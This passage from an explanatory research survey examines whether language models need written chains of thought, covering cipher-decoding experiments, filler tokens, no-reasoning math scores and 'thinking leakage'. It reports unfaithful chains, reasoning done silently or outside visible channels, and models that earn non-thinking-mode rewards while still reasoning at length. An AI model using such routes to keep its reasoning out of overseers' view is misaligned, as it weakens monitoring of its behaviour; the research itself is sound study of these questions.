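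The model had therefore changed its spelling more than its language, which makes rot-13 a poor example of reasoning without human language. However, the decoding tool can only produce tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it would miss any part of the computation that no word expresses. The researchers also taught the model rot-13 using examples. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not be based on English, and the same tool might be unable to read it.

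## What happens on ciphers when the written steps are removed

Rot-13 can also be the problem a model has to solve rather than the code it reasons in. Shift ciphers are well suited to testing whether models need written steps, because a researcher can keep the rule fixed and change only what the model may write. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) came closest to a controlled test in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They gave GPT-4 one coded word at a time and told it the size of the shift. GPT-4 only had to apply a rule, whereas o1-preview also had to discover the rule of its averaging cipher.

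Every answer had seven letters and was made of two tokens, one of three letters and one of four, so that differences in how GPT-4 splits words would not distort the comparison. The researchers sorted the answers into five levels by the probability GPT-2 assigned to them. The top level contained ordinary words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the bottom level contained strings such as "xcbrouw". The researchers coded 100 words from each level with all 25 possible shifts, making 12,500 coded words.

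A program that moves letters along the alphabet would do equally well on the word "mariner" and the nonsense string "xcbrouw", whatever the shift. A model that favors likely text should do better on "mariner". A model that relies on memory should do better at the shifts people use most, especially rot-13, which online forums use to hide spoilers and puzzle answers.

### Four prompts for one task

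Each prompt included one solved example, and the prompts differed in what they led GPT-4 to write:

- The standard prompt gave the coded example and its answer, with no steps in between.
- The letter prompt showed each coded letter next to its decoded letter, as in "f -> s".
- The arithmetic prompt turned each letter into a number from 0 to 25, subtracted the shift, wrapped around if the result was negative, and turned the number back into a letter.
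- The number prompt did the same subtraction without any letters, so that "5,6,13,11" became "18,19,0,24".

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 got nothing right for most shifts. With the letter prompt, it averaged 32% accuracy. It did better with the arithmetic prompt but still made many errors, and it was almost perfect with the number prompt.

The number prompt also had GPT-4 write out every step. Its success on that prompt shows that it could do the arithmetic in writing and that its trouble came from working with letters, but not that it could do the subtraction silently. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's written reasoning was not purely rule-following, since a system that applied the rule exactly would have scored 100% on letters too.

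With the letter prompt, accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and then rose towards 25, apart from a spike at 13. A shift of 25 is easy because moving one letter forward has the same effect as moving 25 back. At shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4's wrong letters clustered where it would land if it moved the right number of letters back instead of forward. For a shift of 22, for example, the correct letter is four forward, but GPT-4 sometimes gave the letter four back.

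Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model showed similar trends. But Llama wrote out steps even with the standard prompt, so its result with that prompt doesn't show how it performs without them. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this behavior to its training on chains of thought.

### Stars in place of letters

The gain from 0% to 32% at a typical shift could have come from the decoded letters or just from the extra tokens. To find out which, Prabhakar and colleagues kept the format of the letter prompt but had GPT-4 write a star in place of each decoded letter, so that it wrote "f -> \*", "g -> \*" and so on before the answer. In a second version, they showed the example first with its letters and then with stars, and told GPT-4 to think about the correct letter each time without writing it down.

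In both versions, accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt. Many of the wrong answers were words associated with codes and computing, such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Javascript". GPT-4 seems to have output likely words based on the topic of the prompt.

GPT-4 wrote about as many tokens with the stars as with the letters, so extra tokens alone were not enough for this model on this task. The tokens had to carry intermediate results, which is the second of the three senses in which a model might need its chain. The experiment doesn't test the third sense, that the tokens must be in human language. A line like "f -> s" is barely English, but it uses the ordinary alphabet. A test of the third sense would have to replace the decoded letters with unfamiliar symbols that carry the same information.

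The stars were also not quite empty filler, because each line still copied out a coded letter. GPT-4 failed without the decoded letters, even though it had the whole coded word spelled out.

One possible objection to the star result is that GPT-4 had never practised working out a letter while writing a star. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier experiment in which models learned to reason over filler after explicit training. The much larger recent models in *Reading Between the Dots* could do some multi-step reasoning over dots. The star result is good evidence about what GPT-4 needed, but it doesn't show that every model would need to write the letters.

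In another test, the researchers corrupted the solved example instead of GPT-4's own steps. They replaced the example's decoded letters with random ones, or described rot-13 and then demonstrated rot-14. GPT-4 did about as well as before. It apparently learned the format from the example and relied on the letters it wrote itself.

### Right answers from wrong chains

If GPT-4 had simply joined up the letters in its chain, a wrong chain would always have led to a wrong answer. The researchers compared the two for 100 ordinary words and 100 very unlikely strings at two shifts, with these results:

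| Words | Shift | Chain right, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Chain wrong, answer right | Chain wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | rot-4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Ordinary | rot-13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely | rot-4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely | rot-13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

On ordinary words in rot-13, GPT-4 wrote a fully correct chain only 16 times but gave the correct answer 70 times. Some of the correct answers that followed faulty chains were probably spelling corrections, since a model that has written S, T, A, Z can guess that the word is "stay". Correcting the spelling causes errors when the answer really is a strange string. On unlikely strings in rot-4, GPT-4 wrote a fully correct chain 21 times but gave a wrong answer in 14 of those cases.

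On ordinary words, GPT-4 recovered from 55 of 84 wrong chains in rot-13 and from 34 of 74 in rot-4. Spelling correction doesn't easily explain this difference. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could get a rot-13 answer either from the letters in its chain or, because it had seen so much rot-13 in training, directly from the coded word. For rot-4, it may have been able to use only the chain.

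The comparison on ordinary words isn't conclusive, because the wrong chains in rot-13 may have contained fewer wrong letters and been easier to repair. The unlikely strings are better evidence, because knowing English doesn't help a model turn a faulty chain into "xcbrouw". GPT-4 still recovered from 19 of 84 wrong chains in rot-13, compared with 1 of 79 in rot-4, so the correct letters must have come from the coded word itself.

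GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters to do well, but its chains of thought were often unfaithful. In more than half of the ordinary rot-13 cases, the letters it wrote did not spell the answer it gave.

### Familiar and unfamiliar shifts

If a model has memorised how to decode a familiar shift, it should be able to do so without writing any steps, but it should fail at unfamiliar shifts. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports this pattern for GPT-4o, tested in December 2024. The model encoded and decoded 25 texts of ordinary words and 25 of nonsense words. One prompt let it write whatever it liked, another told it to output only the answer, and a third told it to write a lookup table for the alphabet first.

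| Texts | Shift | Free to write | Answer only | Lookup table, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 3 | 82% | 64% | 80% |
| Ordinary words | 6 | 40% | 11% | 10% |
| Ordinary words | 9 | 34% | 4% | 2% |
| Nonsense words | 3 | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| Nonsense words | 6 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 9 | 18% | 2% | 2% |

Without written steps, GPT-4o got most ordinary texts right at a shift of 3, which is common in tutorials, but mostly failed at 6 and 9. The shift of 3 gave it little advantage with nonsense words, so it may have memorised how particular words look in that code instead of learning to move any letter three places.

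The first column understates how much the steps helped, because GPT-4o wrote out the letters only when decoding. When encoding, it gave the answer directly, although the prompt allowed it to write out steps. Its decoding and encoding scores therefore provide an unplanned comparison of working with and without steps. Nonsense texts are the fairest test, since the correct output is gibberish in both directions and guessing a likely word doesn't help. At shifts of 3, 6 and 9, GPT-4o correctly decoded 28%, 40% and 32% of these texts, and correctly encoded 4%, 0% and 4%. The steps may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o may also have had more practice at decoding.

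The lookup tables narrow down what the written tokens have to contain. GPT-4o almost always wrote its tables in the right format, and every correctly formatted table had all the right letters. Yet at shifts of 6 and 9, writing a correct table did not help GPT-4o at all. The table contained everything the model needed to know about the rule, but not the result of applying it to each letter of the message. GPT-4o could also write a program that decoded the text correctly when the researchers ran it, and still give a wrong answer itself.

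### How much o1-preview wrote

Researchers couldn't switch off o1-preview's chain of thought, but they could see how many tokens it contained. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used these counts as a second measure of difficulty alongside accuracy.

On messages in a shift cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% when the answer was very improbable to 92% when it was very probable. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 13% on improbable answers and 51% on probable ones in a simple cipher. o1-preview was much better on both kinds of answer, but its accuracy still depended heavily on the answer's probability, which is irrelevant to the cipher's rule. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

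McCoy and colleagues then compared rot-13 with rot-12, which is rare on the internet. On their standard messages, o1-preview was almost equally accurate on both but used far more tokens for rot-12. On messages with less probable answers, it was more accurate on rot-13. Similarly, on acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% when it had to use the first letter of each word and 99.9% when it had to use the second, but it used many more tokens for the second.

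Rot-12 requires no more steps than rot-13, so o1-preview seems to have written more because it had seen the cipher less often.

Some of the extra writing may have expressed doubt about the decoding. Outsiders can't check this for o1-preview, whose chains are hidden, but *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports it in two models with public chains. When the correct answer was a nonsense word, QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, often wrote that its decoding might be wrong because the result did not look like English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote similar doubts in the one case the researchers tried, but decoded it correctly.

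Long chains of reasoning can even hurt performance on a familiar cipher. In the *CipherBank* tests, where every model could write steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 83% of the rot-13 texts and o1 only 60%. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models made more reasoning errors than chat models, many of them on the simpler ciphers, and suggest that reasoning models overanalyse easy problems.

### Why a parallel task can still need written steps

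A model could in principle decode the letters of a shift cipher in parallel, as with the pairs in OpenAI's cipher, so the limit on serial steps doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4 had to write out each one. GPT-4 can decode one letter in a single pass, as it does with the letter prompt when it works out the S in "f -> s".

Scores fall this low partly because errors on individual letters compound. Prabhakar and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. If a model gets each letter right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a seven-letter word right 48% of the time. At 50% per letter, it gets the word right less than 1% of the time. A model that scores near zero without a written chain of thought could therefore still be doing a fair amount of decoding silently.

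GPT-4o could still get some letters right without writing out steps. When it had to give only the answer at shifts of 6, 9 and 12, it got the third letter of ordinary texts right 48% of the time when decoding and 74% when encoding, compared with about 4% for a random guess. The written steps may therefore have improved an ability GPT-4o already had, making it accurate enough on each letter to get the whole text right.

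Another part is tokenisation, the splitting of text into the chunks a model processes. A model may receive "fgnl" as one or two chunks, and it has to recall how each is spelled before it can shift the letters. Memorising the answer for every chunk would be a large task, since there are 17,576 possible three-letter chunks and 25 shifts for each. With the letter prompt, the model copies out the coded letters one at a time, so it no longer has to split a chunk into letters and decode them in the same pass.

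Reading the letters can't be the only difficulty, though, because the lines with stars also spelled out the coded word. The model still has to put the answer together. In the study by Prabhakar and colleagues, the first token of every answer was three letters long, so GPT-4 needed three decoded letters at once to choose it. The model only has to spell if the decoded letters are already written out, but otherwise it has to decode and spell in the same pass.

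A model can make mistakes even when assembling an answer from letters it has already written out. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* reports five attempts by DeepSeek-R1 to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The model produced correct intermediate steps but never the correct answer, "udnler coptzh". In four of the five attempts, the only mistake was two swapped letters, as in "copthz".

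Putting the answer together may also add a little depth back to the problem, because spelling can't start until decoding has finished. Both stages can in principle fit in one pass, but a particular model may have learned to decode so late in the pass that too few layers remain for spelling.

In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues give an example of a model changing letters in its late layers. Like Fang and Marks, they read a model's internal numbers as tokens layer by layer, here in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. When the model turned "water" into "w4t3r", the English word appeared at around layers 22 to 24, the model began to split it at layer 28, and it replaced the letters only in the last two layers. The model was encoding rather than decoding, and it is much smaller than GPT-4, so the example only illustrates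 what GPT-4 might have done. If GPT-4 also finished decoding each letter in its late layers, writing the letter down would have fed it back into the first layer, making every layer available for spelling.

Training explains the rest. The spike at rot-13 and GPT-4o's success at a shift of 3 suggest that a model can learn to decode a cipher without written steps if its training data included the cipher often enough. Examples in the prompt don't replace this training. GPT-4o did almost no better at answering directly when its prompt included 50 solved examples that covered every letter of the alphabet.

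In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that training can remove the need for a written chain of reasoning on some tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They trained one version to reason before answering and another to answer immediately, with otherwise identical settings.

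The researchers then scored the chains on how much the model's answer changed when they cut the chain short, and on whether a second model could get the same answer from the chain without seeing the question. On puzzles where both scores were low, the version that answered immediately was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. Where either score was high, the version that reasoned was more accurate by 18 points.

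On the puzzles with unused chains, practice at answering directly worked just as well. The 18-point gap shows that it doesn't work as well on every task, at least with the amount of training Yu and colleagues used. Many of the puzzles with unused chains involved manipulating grids or bits, where the model seems to have learned shortcuts. A model could plausibly learn a shortcut for decoding shift ciphers too, because it could learn each shift as a fixed mapping.

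A model also needs training to use written steps well. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes an Arizona State University experiment that trained a model from scratch on simple letter rotations. The model's written reasoning worked when the test problems closely resembled its training data and broke down when they differed even moderately. Written steps therefore still depend on training, and they help by replacing one hard operation that was rare in training with several easier ones the model has learned well.

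### Newer models with reasoning switched off

The models in the main experiments are old. Prabhakar and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and o1-preview came out in September 2024. No one appears to have published a repeat of the star experiment on a current frontier model, but several newer tests address part of the same question.

The post *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (March 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a cipher with its thinking disallowed. The cipher added a fixed number to the Unicode value of every character in a sentence (Unicode is the standard numbering of characters on computers). The prompt did not give the number and asked for only the decoded message. Claude succeeded with small numbers and did progressively worse as they moved away from zero.

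Claude therefore both found and applied the rule without writing any steps first. At most shifts, GPT-4 could not do as much even when it had the rule, though the two tests differ in several ways. The post used only six messages for each number, and these were sentences, so Claude could guess some words from the others. After Claude wrote the first decoded word, that word also served as a solved example for the rest.

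One much larger number, 118,784, also worked. Adding it turns ordinary letters into symbols from Byzantine musical notation, and Claude decoded these messages almost perfectly. The post suggests tokenisation may help explain this. One of OpenAI's public tokenisers splits almost every one of these symbols into three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third goes up by one with each letter of the alphabet. If Claude's tokeniser works similarly, the model receives each coded letter separately and in a regular form.

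But tokenisation can't be the whole reason. Adding a number one or two higher should produce symbols that split into tokens in much the same way, yet Claude failed on those. It had apparently learned one specific mapping, though according to the post it is unclear where in the training data that mapping would occur. GPT-4o kept some of its ability when the number was one higher, so the regular tokens may have helped that model generalise a little.

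Gross and colleagues tested newer models on ten ciphers. For each cipher, the models had to encode 15 common words twice, once when given the word and once when given only its definition. The prompts included solved examples and told the models not to think. GPT-5 got all 30 questions right in both rot-13 and a shift of 3. Qwen 3 8B got 5 and 12 right, and similar-sized Llama and Gemma models got none, though many of their answers were wrong by only one or two characters.

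Gross and colleagues don't report how many hidden tokens GPT-5 used, so it may have written a chain anyway to get its perfect score. The words were also very common, and rot-13 and a shift of 3 are the two shifts a model is most likely to have been trained on. When the researchers altered the internal numbers of a small Llama model to push it towards shifts of 7 and 21, it mostly wrote rot-13 instead.

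An informal test from April 2026 shows how easily hidden steps can enter a comparison. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) concluded that even "instant" models can read rot-13, but OpenAI's instant model thought for 7 seconds before answering, and DeepSeek's thought for 21. In its chain of thought, DeepSeek's model listed the coded letters one by one, wrote the decoded letter next to each, and spelled out several words again to check them. This is the same letter-by-letter method that Prabhakar and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 to use.

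*SyntaxBench* (October 2026) avoids this problem by running the same open models with thinking mode on and off, on tasks that require working with individual characters. Given one example, Qwen3.6-27B was more accurate with thinking off, scoring about 90%. For Gemma4-31B, the setting made almost no difference on four tasks where its score was already nearly perfect. The paper's explanation is that when a model has nearly mastered a task, written reasoning adds little information and creates more chances to get the answer's format wrong.

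These models have about 30 billion parameters, so a model no longer has to be very large to handle letters accurately without writing them out. Tokenisation is therefore a weaker reason to think current models need written steps on a cipher. They may still need written steps when the rule is unfamiliar, as GPT-4o did at shifts of 6 and 9. Testing this would require rare shifts and nonsense words.

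## How much recent models solve without any written reasoning

Ciphers test a narrow skill, and a model that struggles to manipulate letters may still solve many other problems without writing out its reasoning. Maths problems are a broader test because they range from trivial to very hard, and they often have a short answer that a model can give immediately. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured how many maths problems recent models can solve with no chain of thought.

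### Answering competition problems at once

Greenblatt compiled two problem sets. One has 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 of these come from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle-school students, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school contests. The other set has 3,000 program-generated arithmetic expressions.

Each prompt included ten solved problems, with answers but no working, and an instruction to reply with only a number. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply himself with "Answer:", so the model could not write anything before its answer.

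Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, solved 45% of the competition problems without written reasoning and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens of reasoning. So it needed written reasoning for about half of the problems it could solve. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro solved 46–47%, Claude Opus 4 solved 37%, and GPT-4 solved 17%. GPT-5.2 is newer than Opus 4.5 but solved only 27%, so a model's release date is a poor guide to how well it does without written reasoning.

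The arithmetic problems have five to seven operations each. One of them is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means "divide and round down". The answer is 2,034. To get it, a model has to multiply, divide, multiply again and subtract twice, and each of these five steps needs the result of the one before. Opus 4.5 got 46% of such problems right immediately. Nobody is likely to have published the answers to randomly generated expressions, so this is good evidence that the model can do several dependent steps in a single forward pass.

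Greenblatt also listed ten competition problems that Opus 4.5 had rated as taking a strong high-school student three to four minutes. The prompt repeated each problem five times, which raised the model's overall score to 51%. One problem it solved was to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle can go with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and the next with any of three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

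The model got this problem wrong: "How many positive 3-digit integers are palindromes and multiples of 11?" A simple method is to try each outer digit from 1 to 9 and look for a middle digit that makes the number divisible by 11. Every outer digit except 5 has exactly one, so the answer is 8. The nine checks don't depend on one another, so a shortage of layers doesn't obviously explain the failure. The octopus problem may have been easier because 105 is the standard count of ways to pair up eight objects, and the model could have recognised it.

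### Telling silent reasoning from memory

Greenblatt built his own problem set because he concluded that the well-known ones were strongly contaminated, meaning that the model had probably seen the problems and answers in training. Without writing out any reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on past problems from the AIME and the AMC (the contest that students take to qualify for the AIME), and on a popular collection called MATH. But it did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. If it had been working out the answers rather than remembering them, it should have failed more often as the problems got harder.

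On his new set, accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder, for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4. He still thinks most of the problems appear in the training text, though probably not beside their answers. About 40 of them come from a university-run tournament held after the model's training cutoff, and he saw no large difference between the sources after accounting for difficulty. The arithmetic scores are also reassuring, since Opus 4.5 did about as well on problems it could not have memorised.

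### Three and a half minutes of human work

A score of 45% is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on how many hard problems the set contains. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, published on 26 December 2025, Greenblatt converted the scores into a time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR had introduced for longer tasks. The time horizon is how long a person would need for the problems that the model gets right half of the time. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and this horizon had been doubling every nine months.

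The weak point is that the human solve times are estimates. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5, with its reasoning on, estimate how long each problem would take a typical AIME participant. He considers the estimates roughly reasonable but says real human times would be better.

If Opus 4.5's time estimates were all twice the true values, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but it would still double every nine months. If Opus 4.5 overestimated the times for hard problems more than for easy ones, the horizon would also seem to grow faster than it does. Greenblatt thinks the estimates probably mean little below half a minute, so the weakest models are hard to place on the trend.

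Another concern is that the model might rate a problem as quick because it finds the problem easy. That would produce a smooth decline in accuracy whatever the true difficulty. The results on the older contests count against this, because Opus 4.5 rated many of those problems as hard and still answered them correctly.

### How a row of dots can help

A model that writes out no reasoning can still do better with filler, such as a row of dots, before its answer. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from filler in 2023, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use it.

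"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a small four-layer model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short strings of digits and has to say whether any three of them add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings work, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 strings, models that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing, while a model with a row of dots before its answer got 100%.

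Pfau and colleagues describe how a model could do this. In one layer, the model adds up a different pair of strings at each dot. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether a third string brings that pair's sum to zero. At the position where it answers, the model then checks whether there was a match at any of the dots. The number of dots has to grow with the square of the list's length to cover all the pairs.

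The model processes the filler dots in parallel. Each dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written "16" can. Even a thousand dots therefore don't let the model do a longer series of steps that each depend on the last.

This is consistent with the theory. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler can still solve only problems in TC⁰, the same limit as for one that answers immediately, as long as the amount of filler grows only polynomially with input length. Filler makes the circuit wider but no deeper. They argue that it probably does let a transformer solve more of the problems inside TC⁰, and give 3SUM as an example.

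Their models learned to use the dots only when half of the training examples had dots and the other half had written chains listing the sums of the pairs. These chains showed the model a method it could run in parallel. When the models were trained with dots alone, accuracy on slightly longer lists stayed at about 71%, the same as with no dots. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most ordinary written reasoning, didn't help either. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

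### From 45% to 51%

Greenblatt's experiments show that large models now benefit from extra text that contains no reasoning, without any special training. When he put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each competition problem, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots raised it to 50%, and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text raised it to 51%. Counting to 30 raised it to 49%, and counting to 3,000 was no better than counting to 100. Showing the problem five times also gave 51%.

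The filler tokens themselves improved the score. A reader had suggested that the model might have taken the prompt's promise of "extra space to process the problem" as a sign that the researcher expected a correct answer. Greenblatt tested this, and the model scored 45.8% with the promise but no filler, and 50.4% with the filler but no explanation.

Repeating the problem helps, but much less than a chain of thought, which added 45 points. Greenblatt estimates that repeating it makes the time horizon about 1.3 times as long. At one doubling every nine months, that is equivalent to a little under four months of progress.

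The effect was larger on arithmetic for some models and absent for others:

| Model | No extra tokens | Counting to 100 | Problem shown 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
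| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the oddest result. Its score fell from 53% to 32% with counting but rose to 68% with repeats. On the competition problems, however, its score rose from 46% to 53% with counting.

Greenblatt's next post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), suggests a possible explanation for the fall. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so he wrote the start of each reply himself and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some amounts of filler made Gemini models reason much more often. If that also happened on the arithmetic problems, part of the fall came from answers marked wrong for including reasoning, rather than from worse arithmetic. There is also a small chance that some answers counted as correct did involve written reasoning, because the service he used might sometimes have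 failed to pass it on.

### What the model does with the extra positions

Filler helps with nested-bracket arithmetic, even though such arithmetic takes many dependent steps and filler can't add any to the model's computation. *Reading Between the Dots* gives the best evidence about what happens. One of its tasks is a short chain of equations, such as "ab is 51, da is twice ab minus 21, what is 3 × da − 79?" A model has to go from 51 to 102, then to 81, 243 and 164. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an openly available model, from 31% to 61%.

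Like Fang and Marks, the researchers read the model's internal numbers as tokens, layer by layer. Without filler, the values in the chain appeared in order through successive layers, all at the position where the model had to answer. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. So the dots seem to have let the model spread the same single-pass calculation over more positions. DeepSeek V3 apparently had enough layers for the chain already, but often made mistakes when it had to do the whole calculation at one position.

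To test whether the model used the numbers it stored at the dots, the researchers copied them from one problem into another. This changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% of cases the model gave the answer to the problem the numbers came from.

Filler can also help a model without hidden reasoning about the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, blocked the filler positions from reading the question while Qwen3-235B solved multiplication problems with no examples in its prompt. The filler still helped, even though those positions could no longer compute anything about the question, so it must have worked in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributes its attention. A gain from filler therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has done hidden reasoning about the problem.

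In his January 2026 post, Greenblatt tested models on questions that chain several facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" To answer, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

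Opus 4.5 can usually do four lookups in a row when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave it tables of all the relevant facts and repeated both the tables and the problem. It then got every two- and three-step question right, and more than 75% of the four-step questions. Recalling a fact from training probably takes more layers than finding it in a table, so fewer recalls fit into one pass.

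### Models that gain nothing from filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models on two tasks, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. One is an arithmetic task that follows Greenblatt's design, and the other is multiplying two four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
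| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |

Whether filler helps depends on the task, the model and the choice of filler. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on arithmetic here, but in *Reading Between the Dots* its accuracy on the chained equations rose from 31% to 46%. With Qwen3.5-397B, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy on multiplication by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits cut it from about 91% to almost zero. With those lists, the model wrote long answers instead of short ones, so the drop doesn't show that it could no longer multiply.

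If GPT-5.5's scores in the table are right, it no longer needs written steps for arithmetic that its predecessor GPT-5.2 mostly got wrong without them. But OpenAI's service doesn't let researchers begin a model's reply, so Baherwani and colleagues could only switch off the reasoning setting and ask for an immediate answer. They warn that this may have biased the results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points from filler on arithmetic, far more than any model whose reply they could begin.

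Smaller models show a different pattern on multiple-choice tests. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points from filler on general-knowledge and science questions, with the smaller models gaining most. In Greenblatt's tests, the weaker models gained little or nothing. The multiple-choice format may explain some of the difference. Bentham and colleagues found that a small model can have a habit of picking one letter. Anything that disturbs this habit can change the model's score without any extra reasoning. Greenblatt's tests require the model to produce a number instead of choosing a letter.

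### When "off" is not off

Switching off a model's reasoning mode doesn't always stop it from reasoning in writing. Opus 4.5 did almost as well with its thinking disabled as with it enabled on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch, showed that the model was using its tool for running Python programs to write out its reasoning. It wrote long comments in its code, had the program print something simple, and then repeated the process. Anyone who looked only at the setting and the score would have concluded that Opus 4.5 could do research-level mathematics without written reasoning. Greenblatt's test of the same model avoids this problem, because the model had no tools and its reply began with the answer.

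Many open models have a thinking mode that can be turned off, but a model can still write out its reasoning when it is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME and got 63% with thinking on and 24% with it off. With thinking off, the model still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem, compared with 11,394 with it on. It left the thinking section empty and reasoned in the answer instead, using words like "wait". The test therefore compared long written reasoning with shorter written reasoning, and the score with none could be much lower than 24%.

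*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tried to remove this leakage in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. With thinking off, a version with ordinary training scored 35% and used about six words like "wait" or "hmm" per answer. When the researchers separated the thinking and non-thinking modes inside the network, the count fell to 0.35 per answer and accuracy with thinking off rose to 45%, while accuracy with thinking on stayed at about 61%. The score evidently didn't depend on these hesitation words. But a model can write out a whole calculation without writing "wait", so a low count doesn't show that it answered without steps.

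Shortening a model's chain of reasoning is a poor substitute for removing it. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of problems with no explicit reasoning but only 17% with its chain cut to half the usual length. A model that runs out of tokens partway through a long solution may have no usable answer, while one that has to answer immediately at least gives its best guess.

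Training can make the leakage worse. Developers sometimes use reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers in non-thinking mode, and may give a higher reward for a correct answer in that mode. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) explains that a reply counts as non-thinking because of how it begins, so a model can begin with the required format, then reason at length and still receive the reward. In one earlier project that set no limit on length, the non-thinking replies became nearly as long as the thinking ones. Other developers have capped the number of tokens to prevent this.

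*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) tested how much of the improvement from such training comes from leakage by intervening on models' weights, internal activations and attention. It attributes a large part to behaviour that the model already had in thinking mode and now also shows with thinking off. So when a newer version of a model scores higher with thinking off, it may have become better at silent reasoning or started to reason in its answers. Counting the tokens in the whole reply, including any tool calls, is the simplest way to find out which.

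## Whether the need disappears or moves to harder tasks

Models can quickly stop needing written reasoning for a given set of problems. Without it, GPT-5.2 got most of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems wrong, while GPT-5.5 apparently solved nearly all of them. But people also give newer models harder problems, which may require a great deal of written reasoning. The need could shrink on every fixed task without ever going away, because the hardest problems a model can solve might always require written reasoning.

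Researchers can take a task with adjustable size and measure the largest version a model solves with a chain of thought and the largest it solves without one, then track how both limits change as models improve. The need for written reasoning is disappearing if the limit without a chain of thought catches up, and it is moving to harder tasks if the limit with one rises at least as fast.

### Which tasks gained from a chain in 2024

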